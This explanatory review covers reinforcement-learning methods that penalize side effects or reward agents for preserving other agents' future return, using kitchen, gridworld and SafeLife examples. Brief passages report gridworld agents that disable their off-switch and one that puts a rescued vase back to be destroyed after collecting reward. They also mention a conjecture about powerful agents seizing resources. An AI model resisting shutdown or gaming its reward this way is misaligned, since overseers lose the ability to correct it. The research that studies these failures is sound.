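# Penalizing reductions in other agents' expected future return in reinforcement learning

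## Side effects, future return and one agent acting before others

Considerate reinforcement learning trains artificial agents to do their own task without spoiling the environment for whoever uses it next. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, where the reward is a number the designer assigns to the outcome of each action. The considerate approach adds to that number an estimate of how well other people or machines could still do in the environment the agent leaves behind.

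*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a kitchen that university students share. A robot takes ingredients from the fridge, makes a salad and leaves before the students cook. If the designer has rewarded only making the salad, the robot leaves the fridge door open, because closing it takes an extra step and earns no reward. The remaining food spoils, and the next cook cannot make a meal.

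The robot in this story has learned its task perfectly well. The problem is its reward, which has no term that depends on the fridge door. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes the general case. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so an agent that optimizes it may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on the task. In the paper's example, a robot knocks over a vase because it stands on the shortest path. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalize breaking it, but nobody can list in advance everything else that matters, including the walls, the electrical sockets, the stove, the tap and other people's food.

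A side effect is a change to the world that the stated objective neither asks for nor forbids, such as a fridge left open. Breaking eggs is not a side effect if the task is to make an omelette. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use the omelette example to show that a flat ban on irreversible actions is too strict, because an agent under such a ban could never make an omelette, however high the reward.

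Under this definition, a side effect need not be bad. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) defines negative side effects as undesired effects that the agent's model leaves out and that occur in addition to the intended ones. In one example, a robot dirties a rug by pushing a box across it, because the designer's model did not include the rug. A user might tolerate the dirt, however, if going around the rug took ten times as long. So whether the effect is undesired, and how much it matters, depends on who is judging it.

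Amodei and colleagues had already called side effects a proxy for negative externalities, the economists' term for costs that fall on people who had no part in a decision. They added, "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." For example, a robot that washes a pan someone left in the sink changes the kitchen but harms nobody. Their reason for penalizing change in general is that the present state of an environment may already reflect what people want, so a disruption is more likely to be bad than good. Because this argument is about averages, it doesn't settle whether to penalize a change that one person welcomes and another suffers from.

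Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues therefore drop the proxy and count a side effect as negative if it impedes the future wellbeing or agency of other agents. To apply this definition, they need a numerical measure of how well another agent can still do, and reinforcement learning already has one in expected future return.

### States, returns and values

The usual mathematical model of an agent in an environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward function and a discount factor. A state of the kitchen would record where the robot stands, what it holds, what is in the fridge and whether the door is open. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The state must therefore include everything about the past that affects the future,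 as Sutton and Barto (2018) explain in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. If food spoils after an hour, the state must include how long the door has been open. This requirement matters for side effects because a robot whose states leave out the door cannot distinguish an open fridge from a shut one, and no change to its reward will help.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. An agent that follows a policy from some moment on collects a series of rewards, and the return is their sum. Designers often discount the later rewards, multiplying each by a further factor γ (between 0 and 1) for every step of delay. The value function V gives the return to expect from each state under a given policy:

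V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ is the reward for the step after that, and E is the average over any randomness.

Sutton and Barto note that designers often give a robot that must escape a maze a reward of −1 for every time step until it gets out. Without discounting (γ = 1), a value of −6 then means that the agent is six steps from its goal, or six on average if chance is involved. With γ = 0.9, the value at six steps is about −4.69. In both cases a shorter route has a higher value, so an agent that maximizes its return tries to escape quickly. Once the agent reaches a terminal state, it cannot leave and collects no further reward.

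The experiments in *Be Considerate* use Q-learning, which estimates a value Q(s, a) for each state and action. This value is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The agent starts with arbitrary estimates. After each step, it moves its estimate for the action just taken towards the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. It doesn't need to learn the transition probabilities. Once the estimates are close to the values of the best policy, the agent picks the action with the highest Q in each state.

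Suppose the robot has finished its salad and is standing beside the open fridge, six steps from the exit. Walking straight out has a Q-value of −6, and closing the door first has a Q-value of −7, so a well-trained robot walks out and leaves the door open. More training will not change this, because ordinary episodic training resets the environment to a standard start after each run, with the fridge shut and full again.

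At the exit, the robot's own value is zero whether the fridge is open or shut, but a student's value depends on the door. Suppose she receives −1 per step until she reaches her goal and needs eight steps to make a meal from a full fridge. Her value is −8 if the robot has shut the door. If the food has spoiled because the door was left open, she never reaches her goal, and her undiscounted return falls without limit (with γ = 0.9, it levels off at −10). The difference between her two values measures the harm, which the robot's return does not include.

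### One agent finishes, then others begin

To account for that gap, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues use a simplified model with two stages. In the first, the acting agent works alone until it reaches a terminal state. It is the only agent that learns. In the second, the other agents follow fixed policies they acquired earlier, and the designer can neither control them nor offer them incentives. The model uses the other agents' value functions to assess the state in which the acting agent stopped. These agents need not start from exactly that state, because a value function can average over known starting positions. For example, a student may come in through the door regardless of where the robot parked.

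The arrangement resembles an earlier one from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020). They argue that side effects matter because the designer may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. Their model therefore has a current task and an unknown future task, and the environment isn't reset between them. A robot that has smashed the vase can no longer get reward for putting flowers in it. The same agent does both tasks in their model, whereas in the shared kitchen a different agent acts second.

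In practice, agents seldom act strictly one after another. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) concede this in an earlier version of *Be Considerate*, and name a household robot that works while the residents are away as a case that comes reasonably close. They also describe an agent that takes a tool from a shed and keeps it for its whole shift, long after it has stopped needing it, while others wait all day to use it. If the agent puts the tool back at the end, an assessment of the final state detects no harm. For such cases, the 2021 version has a second formula, which gives the acting agent a share of the others' expected rewards at every step while they work alongside it. The others still follow fixed policies, but the designer now needs estimates of their reward functions instead of their value functions.

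This setting has several agents, but it differs from multi-agent reinforcement learning, which the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as an area in which multiple agents learn to interact optimally in a shared environment. When all the agents learn at once, each agent's changing policy alters the situation the others are learning about. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) surveys methods for coping with this. The difficulty doesn't arise when the other agents' policies are fixed, because a student with a set routine is then part of the acting agent's environment, just as the oven is, and an ordinary single-agent algorithm such as Q-learning is enough.

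This choice means the model cannot represent a student who learns to check the fridge after the robot has been there, or who gets fed up and locks the robot out. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues defend it on practical grounds, arguing that in many real settings a robot cannot make people cooperate consistently and rationally, or even cooperate at all. A method that works without their cooperation is therefore worth having, even if it is somewhat less realistic.

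### Three reference states

Judging whether an agent has made things worse requires a state to compare against. In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues write the modified reward as r − β·d, where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the current state deviates from a reference state, called a baseline, and β is the weight of the penalty. The choice of baseline determines which changes are penalized, and three candidates recur in the literature.

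The simplest baseline is the initial state, the state of the environment when the agent starts work. Krakovna and colleagues test it in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer who eats it. The dish is uneaten in the initial state, so the customer's meal counts as a deviation even though the agent didn't cause it. Amodei and colleagues had warned in 2016 that an agent penalized for any distance from the initial state has a reason to resist every change, including natural processes and the actions of others.

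Another candidate is the state that would exist by now if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that state too, so the meal does not count as a deviation. The 2018 paper gives a different example for this reference state, in which a vase on a belt will break when it reaches the end and the agent's job is to lift it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the intact vase counts as a deviation. "Never acting" also needs a careful definition. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may not be passive at all. What happens without the agent can also be unsafe, but Krakovna and colleagues, in the 2020 paper, still want the reference state to represent it, so that the agent is not held responsible for outcomes it did not cause.

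The last candidate for the reference state is the state that would exist if the agent had skipped only its current action. In the 2020 paper's example, an agent opens the front door to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door behind it. One step after the door opens, doing nothing means leaving it open, so the reference state includes an open door and soon a broken vase. The same applies to the fridge once the robot has pulled it open.

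Researchers can partly fix this by simulating what would follow from both states if the agent did nothing further, and comparing the two futures. The agent then receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. But the penalty is the same whether or not the agent later closes the door, so the agent has no reason to go back and close it.

In the shared kitchen, the initial state and the never-acting state are the same as long as nothing changes by itself while the robot cooks. The fridge is shut and full in both. The two states differ if the milk would have gone sour anyway.

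Researchers disagree about whose future abilities the extra reward term should track, and whether it should reward increases as well as penalize decreases. One approach is to protect the acting agent's own future abilities, which helps the students to the extent that they can still cook in the kitchen whenever the robot can. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues instead propose rewarding the agent for the return that others could still obtain, averaged over the goals they might have. A more cautious variant of their proposal lowers the agent's reward when that return falls below its level in the reference state, but gives no reward for raising it.

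## The case for protecting the agent's own future abilities

A self-regarding penalty lowers an agent's reward when an action changes what that agent could still do or obtain. In the shared kitchen, such a penalty gives the robot a reason to shut the fridge, because it might have to cook again and couldn't use spoiled food. The designer doesn't need to know who the students are, what they like to eat or how many will turn up.

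*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) explains why preserving an agent's own abilities could protect much more than its next task. It describes reward design as a repeated game in which the designers write a reward function, the agent optimizes it, and the designers notice what went wrong and write a better one. The correction comes too late if the agent has already broken equipment that the corrected task requires. Nobody knows the correct objective in advance, but some actions interfere with many objectives at once. Paint on the factory floor interferes with every objective that involves a clean floor, and damage to a versatile machine affects every product it could have made. An agent that remains able to pursue arbitrary objectives will therefore often remain able to pursue the correct one.

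In that game the same agent carries out the corrected task, so its own abilities are what the designers want to preserve. If somebody else uses the factory next, the agent's abilities serve as a proxy for that person's, which is plausible because a broken machine is usually broken for everyone. The proxy also avoids a risk that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues concede in their own approach, where a wrong estimate of what others value can lead the agent to harm them.

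### Relative reachability

The oldest of the three main methods measures which states the agent can still get to. Krakovna and colleagues, in their 2018 paper, define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

Here N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and the maximum is over all policies. With γ = 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0.

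The obvious penalty is 1 − R(s; s′), where s is the current state and s′ the reference state. It rises as the agent loses the ability to get back to s′. But any irreversible action takes this penalty straight to its maximum of 1, so an agent that has to break one vase for its task pays nothing extra for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability avoids this by considering every state the agent might want to reach:

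d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The sum runs over all states y in the set S, and |S| is the number of states. For each y, the formula compares how easily the agent could reach it from the reference state and from the current state. It counts gains as zero and averages the losses over all states.

A small gridworld shows the difference between the simple penalty and relative reachability. A box blocks the agent's way to a goal. On the shortest route the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently, and on a slightly longer route it pushes the box to the right. Both pushes are irreversible in the strict sense, because even if the agent pushes the box back from the right, the agent ends up on the other side of it. The simple penalty is therefore 1 either way, and agents trained with it took the short route whichever reference state Krakovna and colleagues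 used. The relative reachability penalty is higher for the corner, since the agent can no longer reach any state in which the box is somewhere else, and agents trained with this penalty took the longer route.

This formula measures reachability only for the acting agent. The paper tests all three reference states and gets the most consistent results with the state that would exist if the agent had skipped only its current action. To catch delayed effects, it simulates the two do-nothing futures described earlier and averages reachability along each, weighting the state k steps ahead by (1 − γ)γᵏ.

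The agent records reachability in a table with an entry for every pair of states. It initially treats every state as unreachable from every other, and after each move it updates all the pairs that the move connects. An environment with 10,000 states needs 100 million entries, and Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact method is not practical beyond gridworlds. They also use a perfect simulator to determine what would happen if the agent did nothing.

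Doing nothing can be a poor baseline. In the paper's example, a car on a winding road will crash if the driver does nothing, so an agent at the wheel receives no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats. The formula also gives every state the same weight, although people care far more about some states than others. The paper's proposed remedy is to learn the weights from human feedback, which would probably improve the penalty but would also bring back some of the information about people that the method was meant to avoid needing.

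### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and his co-authors generalize this from reaching states to collecting rewards. In attainable utility preservation, the designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which need not include the correct one. The agent learns a Q-value for each of them alongside its task, and pays for actions that change those values:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

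modified reward = r(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

∅ means doing nothing on this step, so the reference is again the state that would follow if the agent skipped its current action. The division expresses the change as a share of what the agent could have obtained anyway, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose two auxiliary rewards have values of 4 and 6 if the robot waits, and 3 and 8 if it acts. The changes add up to 1 + 2 = 3, and dividing by 4 + 6 = 10 gives a penalty of 0.3. With the paper's default λ of 0.67, this subtracts about 0.2 from the robot's task reward.

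The robot is penalized for the gain from 6 to 8 as well as for the loss. Turner and colleagues chose to penalize gains because, if doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that disables its off-switch greatly increases what it can later obtain, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues confirm the effect in experiments with the reference state in which the agent never acts, but note that penalizing every gain in ability also gives the agent less reason to bring about changes that people would welcome.

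The 2019 experiments used five small gridworlds, including the box in the corner, a human who paces across the agent's path, and an off-switch. Attainable utility preservation achieved the best outcome in all five. Relative reachability, with the never-acting reference state, failed in two. In one, its agent disabled the off-switch. In the other, it rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to be destroyed.

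The successful agent had a perfect model of its environment and planned nine steps ahead. A version without a model also disabled the off-switch, because the formula compared doing so with waiting only one step. If the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays switched on, disabling the switch now and waiting differ in value by only 1, since an agent that waits can still disable the switch on the next step. Compared with an actual shutdown, the difference would be 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the paper's discount factor of 0.996.

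For each auxiliary reward function in these tests, the experimenters drew a random number between 0 and 1 for every state. They normally used 30 such functions, but five were enough in the box test. If values for different goals were unrelated, the agent would probably need an enormous number of random goals before one happened to favour leaving the box alone. Turner and colleagues conclude that the values are correlated. This is the main empirical support for the idea that an agent can protect an unknown goal by protecting arbitrary ones, but it is limited because in a world of a few dozen states, a stuck box changes a large part of what the agent can reach.

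The test with the pacing human comes closest to protecting another person. The agent avoided bumping into the human without any model of what the human wanted. However, the simulated human disappears on contact, as a breakable object would. The random rewards depend on the whole state, so the disappearance changes the agent's own expected returns, which triggers the penalty.

### SafeLife

In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Wainwright and Eckersley built a much harder test from Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many living neighbours it has. They wrote that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried to apply attainable utility preservation to such environments.

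A SafeLife agent earns reward for creating grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. Its reward doesn't depend on the fragile green patterns in its way. The side-effect score measures how far the final arrangement of green cells is from the one that would have developed without the agent. Each disturbed pattern adds roughly 4 to the score.

The environment had billions of states, too many to draw a random number for each one. Instead, the agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps to collect observations for training an autoencoder, a neural network that here compressed each observation into a single number. That number served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning Q-values for it and the last 3.9 million learning its task with the penalty, whose weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. A comparison agent used the same learning algorithm,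 PPO, on the task reward alone.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the comparison agent's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green patterns | 28% | higher |
| Create grey cells, more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Create grey cells, with new yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

These were good results for 2020, when no earlier general method had reduced side effects in so complex an environment without giving up much of the reward, as far as the authors knew. They are also uneven. A cruder penalty on any difference from the initial state caused fewer side effects in the second and fourth tasks, although it earned less reward, and in the third task it usually earned none. The authors tested the agents in the same environments they had trained them in. The outcome also depended on the weight. At a final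 λ of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving altogether. (More recently, Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight of a similar penalty automatically.)

Surprisingly, one auxiliary reward was enough. Turner and colleagues suggest that destroying a pattern lowers the best obtainable return for a wide range of goals, so a penalty based on almost any one of them will reflect the damage. That might explain why a single reward worked well, but not why the agent did worse with four or eight, which they leave as an open question. The experiment also doesn't show whether the penalty protects other agents. Turner and colleagues write, "We neither assume nor model the presence of another agent," and the green patterns matter in SafeLife because its designers decided that they do.

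### The future-task reward

The earlier methods subtract a penalty for lost ability. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues instead use their model of a current and an unknown future task to derive a reward for retained ability. The auxiliary reward in state s is

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) Vᵢ(s)

Each possible future task i is to reach a particular goal state, and F(i) is the probability that this task comes next. The paper makes all goal states equally likely. Vᵢ(s) is E[γᴺ], where N is the number of steps the acting agent would need to reach the goal from s, so Vᵢ(s) equals the reachability of that goal. The number β sets how much future tasks matter, and the paper uses the highest value at which the agent still completes its current task.

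The factor D(s) is the probability that the new task begins in state s. The discount factor γ is interpreted as the probability that the current task continues for another step, so D(s) is 1 − γ before the current task ends. At the terminal state, the new task is certain to begin, so D(s) is 1.

This choice has a useful consequence. Suppose the agent waits for k steps in a place where the average value of future tasks is v, and then finishes there. Its discounted auxiliary reward is

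(1 − γ)βv(1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹) + γᵏβv = βv

The total is the same for every k, so the agent gains nothing by delaying the end of its task to keep collecting the auxiliary reward.

This basic form has no reference state, so the agent is also rewarded for making future tasks easier than they would have been. A second version adds a reference state s′, the state that would exist by now if the agent had followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, from the start. Two hypothetical copies of the agent, one starting from the actual state s and the other from s′, pursue the same goal, and the reward arrives only when both have reached it. In a deterministic environment, the value of the task is then min(Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(s′)), so the agent earns nothing extra for making the task easier than it would be from s′.

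This version is closely related to relative reachability. The loss used in relative reachability, max(Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s), 0), equals Vᵢ(s′) − min(Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(s′)). The agent's behaviour does not affect Vᵢ(s′), so reducing the loss is equivalent to increasing the minimum.

In the experiments, the agent estimates the reward by sampling ten future tasks and determining how quickly it could complete each. Krakovna and colleagues compare an exact calculation with a neural network that estimates the value for any pair of state and goal. They also include an older method that rewards only the ability to return to the initial state, which is equivalent to having a single future task. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode over the last 1,000 training episodes.

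| Auxiliary reward | Vase in the way | Box in the way | Two coins, two boxes | Three coins, three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to the initial state | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reward for returning to the start works only where the agent can finish its task without doing anything irreversible. Coins vanish when the agent collects them, so in the last two environments it loses that reward however it treats the boxes and has no reason to spare them. The future-task agent goes around the boxes because many possible future tasks involve moving them. Adding the reference state did not change the number of side effects, but it stopped the agent from taking the customer's dish in the sushi restaurant. The neural network could run where the exact method ran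 out of memory, but the agent using it still caused about one side effect per episode in the largest environment.

The abilities are again the acting agent's. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues later proved that, without discounting, the basic future-task reward is a special case of their own reward.

### From people's abilities to the agent's own

Another argument for self-regarding penalties starts from how events affect people. In *Deducing Impact*, Turner (2019) observes that a traffic jam matters a lot to commuters who are running late and hardly at all to anyone else. The post is part of his series *Reframing Impact*, which treats an event's impact on someone as a change in their "attainable utility", or how well they can get what they want.

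One would expect the series to go on to penalize agents for lowering the attainable utility of people. Instead it recommends penalizing an agent for changing its own, and above all for gaining power, meaning the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The argument has three steps:

1. Some events, such as a meteor strike, ruin almost everyone's ability to achieve almost anything. These are the catastrophes most worth preventing.
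2. A capable agent with the wrong goal would cause such a catastrophe mainly because control over resources helps with nearly every goal. People would lose what the agent took. Turner offers this as a conjecture.
3. An agent that pays for gaining power has no such reason to take the resources. People therefore keep their abilities, even if the agent cannot tell who they are or what they want.

If this works, designers can skip some very hard problems, such as specifying how a machine should recognize a person or represent a person's wishes. Turner doesn't regard the published formulas as a full implementation of the idea, so the SafeLife results don't test the conjecture.

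The third step depends on a link between the agent's abilities and everybody else's, and the link in the series differs from the one in the technical papers. A smashed machine is a loss for everyone, whereas a seized resource is a transfer from others to the agent. When the agent in the first section keeps a tool from the shed for its whole shift, it can do more and the people waiting for the tool can do less. Relative reachability does not penalize the agent's gain, so it gives the agent no reason to put the tool back. Attainable utility preservation can penalize the gain because it counts increases as well as decreases.

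Neither link covers the traffic jam. Suppose a delivery robot blocks a road while it unloads, delaying the commuters behind it by half an hour. The robot can drive off at any time, so it has lost almost no ability and gained none. The SafeLife paper shows that if the agent needs at most k steps to get from either of two states to the other, the two states' values under any reward between 0 and 1 differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and k = 2, that is 1.9 out of a possible 10. The bound depends on how quickly the acting agent can undo what it did and doesn't account for the commuters' delay.

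The traffic jam example doesn't refute Turner's conjecture, because a traffic jam is not a catastrophe. But the series opens with a kind of impact that its own penalty would largely fail to penalize. The argument is most persuasive for a powerful agent that could take over resources on a large scale, and it has little bearing on a kitchen robot that gets in people's way.

Even a powerful agent's ability to achieve a goal for someone is different from that person's own ability to achieve it. In one example from the series, a person seizes another's settlement and hires guards. The new owner could still let the old one farm there, but has no obligation to. Similarly, a robot that locks the students out of the kitchen may be as able as ever to cook them a meal. A measure of the robot's ability to get the students fed would then show no loss, although the students can no longer cook for themselves.

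## The case for rewarding what other agents can still obtain

A robot that locks the students out of the kitchen keeps all its own abilities, but each student's expected return falls sharply. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues therefore base the extra reward on the students' returns. They argue that an agent should weigh how its actions affect the wellbeing and agency of others in order to act safely.

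Their main reason is that the same change can help one person and hurt another. A measure of how much the kitchen has changed from its earlier state, or of what the robot can still do in it, gives one number for everybody. If each student has a separate value function, one student's value can rise while another's falls, and the designer can decide how to handle the conflict.

The 2021 preprint included passive processes such as climate and waterways among the "others", while the 2022 conference paper refers only to agents, mainly humans. The narrower definition is easier to apply because a river has no goals from which a designer could derive a value function.

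*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) restates the same researchers' view that an agent aligned with many different people should pursue its own goal in a way that contributes to the welfare of the group. The agent need not conform to those people's preferences or to social norms. A robot chef will still often follow norms, such as cleaning up after cooking and leaving some milk in the fridge, because the next students to use the kitchen would do worse otherwise.

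### The considerate reward

The acting agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. Its reward is

r_value(s, a, s′) = α₁·r₁(s, a, s′), if s′ is not terminal

r_value(s, a, s′) = α₁·r₁(s, a, s′) + γ·α₂·F(s′), if s′ is terminal

Here r₁ is the reward for the agent's own task, and F(s′) is a single number that measures how well other agents could do from the state in which the agent stops. The designer computes F(s′) from a finite set of value functions V, each with a probability P(V). The weights α₁ and α₂ are called "caring coefficients". With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, the agent receives its original reward, and with α₁ = 0 it is indifferent to its own task reward.

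The factor γ comes from the Q-learning update, which discounts the value of the next state. That value is normally zero at a terminal state, but the considerate reward in effect replaces the zero with α₂·F(s′). The learning algorithm stays the same, but the agent must be able to tell when it has reached a terminal state.

In this example, the robot is beside the open fridge, six steps from the exit, and γ, α₁ and α₂ all equal 1. The next student needs eight steps to make a meal if the food is fresh, and gives up after 50 steps if it has spoiled. Walking straight out now has a value of −6 − 50 = −56, while closing the door first has a value of −7 − 8 = −15. Under the original reward, the values were −6 for walking straight out and −7 for closing the door first, so the robot left the door open.

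Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues deliberately leave open what a value function V represents. Each V could belong to a different student, in which case P(V) is the chance that a particular student comes next. Or all of them could belong to one known student who may want salad, soup or cookies, and P(V) is then the chance that the student has a particular goal. A single V could also be an aggregate for several people. The designer doesn't have to know how many people there are.

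Because the probabilities sum to 1, averaging the Vs when each belongs to one student gives a kitchen with twenty users no more weight than a kitchen with one. A designer who wants every student to count in full must raise α₂, use an aggregate V for the sum of their returns, or use a version of the reward with a separate coefficient for each agent.

A value function also reflects another agent's actual abilities and behavior, whereas the future-task reward assumes that whoever does the next task acts optimally and has the acting agent's body. For example, V can represent the expected return of a short student who can't reach the top shelf, or of one who always takes the long way round. The preprint does not try to solve the separate problem of how a designer would get such value functions.

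### The average and the worst case

The simplest choice for F is the expected future return:

F(s′) = Σ P(V)·V(s′)

The alternative is the worst case, the lowest value among all the value functions with a positive probability:

F(s′) = min V(s′), over all V with P(V) > 0

The two can recommend different actions. Suppose the robot can leave the only frying pan in either of two places, and three students are equally likely to come next. Their values would be as follows.

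| Where the pan is | Student A | Student B | Student C | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the stove | −5 | −5 | −20 | −10 | −20 |
| On the low shelf | −9 | −9 | −13 | −10.3 | −13 |

An agent with the average form leaves the pan by the stove, and an agent with the worst-case form puts it on the low shelf.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues show the same difference in a gridworld with a doll. Six agents enter one at a time, each from its own door. Each agent's task is to play with the doll, leave it somewhere for the next agent and go out the way it came in, with a reward of −1 per step. The first agent is the learner, with α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 10. Without any extra reward, it takes the doll with it when it leaves. With the average form, its best policy is to leave the doll as close as possible to most of the doors. With the worst-case form, it puts the doll where the distance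 to the furthest agent is smallest.

The average form lets the agent trade one person's loss against gains for others. With the pan by the stove instead of on the shelf, student C is seven steps worse off, but two other students save four steps each. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes a similar proposal, in which an AI system tries to increase the total power of humans, and lists redistribution of power between people as a likely consequence. The paper leaves open whether this is undesirable, because it happens only when the total rises. The formula for the considerate reward does not resolve this question either.

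The worst-case form protects student C, and the preprint recommends it for avoiding rare disasters. But it ignores how rare they are. If a value function with a probability of one in a million has the lowest value, it alone determines F. The worst-case form can also make the agent careless. Suppose a fourth student is locked out of the building, so her value is −50 whatever the robot does. The minimum is then −50 wherever the pan is, and the robot has no reason to consider the other three students unless it would push one of them below −50.

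What V represents matters more for the minimum than for the average. If the value functions belong to different students, the minimum protects the worst-off student. If they are guesses about one student, it protects her under the guess where she fares worst, which may be a goal she has never had. To protect the worst-off agent, the preprint also gives a form that averages over the guesses about each agent and then takes the minimum over agents. This follows the "maximin" principle of judging a society by its worst-off member.

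When α₂ is positive, the average form rewards the agent for making others better off than they were, and the worst-case form does so when the lowest value rises. A third choice of F removes this reward but keeps the penalty for making others worse off.

### Skills that others can still start

Return is an indirect measure of agency, so Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also offer a direct one. Their measure uses options, the reinforcement learning term for skills that take several steps. An option consists of an initiation set (the states from which an agent can start it), a policy, and a rule for when to stop. For example, "collect a package" might be an option that a person can start only with access to a certain key.

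The options form needs only the initiation sets. If P(I) is the probability that someone will next attempt the option with initiation set I, then

F(s′) = Σ P(I)·1[s′ ∈ I]

The bracket equals 1 if the final state belongs to the initiation set and 0 otherwise. F is therefore the probability that the next person can start what they want to do.

The paper's example is a mail room that opens with a single key, which an agent can leave in Room 1, Room 2 or the Common Area. Of the five other agents, two can enter Room 1, four can enter Room 2, and all five can enter the Common Area. If each is equally likely to come next, F is 0.4 when the acting agent leaves the key in Room 1, 0.8 in Room 2 and 1 in the Common Area. The acting agent can enter all three, so it keeps its own access wherever it leaves the key.

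The coefficient α₂ then determines how many extra steps the agent will take to benefit others. With a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, the agent will walk up to 0.6·α₂ extra steps to leave the key in the Common Area instead of Room 1.

This form requires less knowledge from the designer, who needs to know only which skills people have and where those skills can start. It also discards a lot of information. For example, a key at the far end of the Common Area counts the same as a key beside the mail room door, although everyone has to walk further to fetch it. If the set contains only options that were available when the agent began, the term rewards preserving abilities but not creating new ones.

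To include quality as well, the paper multiplies the bracket by a value function:

F(s′) = Σ P(I, V)·1[s′ ∈ I]·V(s′)

The product protects people only if the values of the options they can start are positive, and in all the step-cost examples they are negative. A student who can start cooking and needs eight steps contributes −8. If the robot makes cooking impossible, the bracket becomes 0 and so does her contribution, so the robot scores higher by blocking her.

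Other researchers avoid estimating goals altogether. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) measures a person's power by their capability to attain a wide range of possible goals, on the grounds that people's goals change and predictions of them are always uncertain. The considerate reward can come close to this if the designer spreads P(V) over many goals. The designer can also concentrate P(V) on a few likely goals, which makes the reward more useful if that guess is right but riskier otherwise.

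### Harm that the agent undoes before it finishes

All these versions of F depend only on the final state, so two runs that end in the same state receive the same F. Suppose an agent borrows a hammer from the shed and needs it for 10 steps of a 100-step shift. It could take four extra steps to return the hammer straight away, or keep it and drop it off on the way out with no extra steps. F is the same either way, but if the agent keeps the hammer to save four steps, another worker waits 90 steps for it.

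Recording the wait in the state would not help, because a value function covers only the return still to come. The worker's 90 lost steps are in the past by the time the agent finishes. They would lower V only if they had lasting consequences, such as a missed deadline.

Within the two-stage model this is no mistake, since nobody else is around while the acting agent works. For settings where others are around, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give the agent a share of the others' rewards on every step:

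r_sim(s, a, s′) = α₁·r₁(s, a, s′) + Σᵢ αᵢ Σⱼ P(rᵢⱼ)·rᵢⱼ(s, a, s′)

The first sum runs over the other agents, and the second runs over the reward functions rᵢⱼ that agent i might have, weighted by their probabilities. If the worker receives −1 for each step she waits and has a coefficient of 1, the acting agent now loses 90 if it keeps the hammer and 4 if it returns it.

The formula also covers the two-stage case if the acting agent keeps receiving this reward until everyone has finished. After the acting agent stops, the others' remaining rewards add up, on average, to their value in the state where it stopped. The terminal form gives the acting agent this expected sum as a single reward when it stops.

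The preprint tests the simultaneous form in a small world where two agents each have to make a box, and both need the same key. The second agent follows a fixed rule and waits at the storage place whenever the key is missing. When the acting agent ignored the second agent, it left with the key, and the second agent's return was −123. When the acting agent put a small weight on the second agent's reward, it took one extra step to return the key, and the second agent's return rose to −33. The researchers had to remove some actions from this world because the number of states grows considerably when two agents move at the same time.

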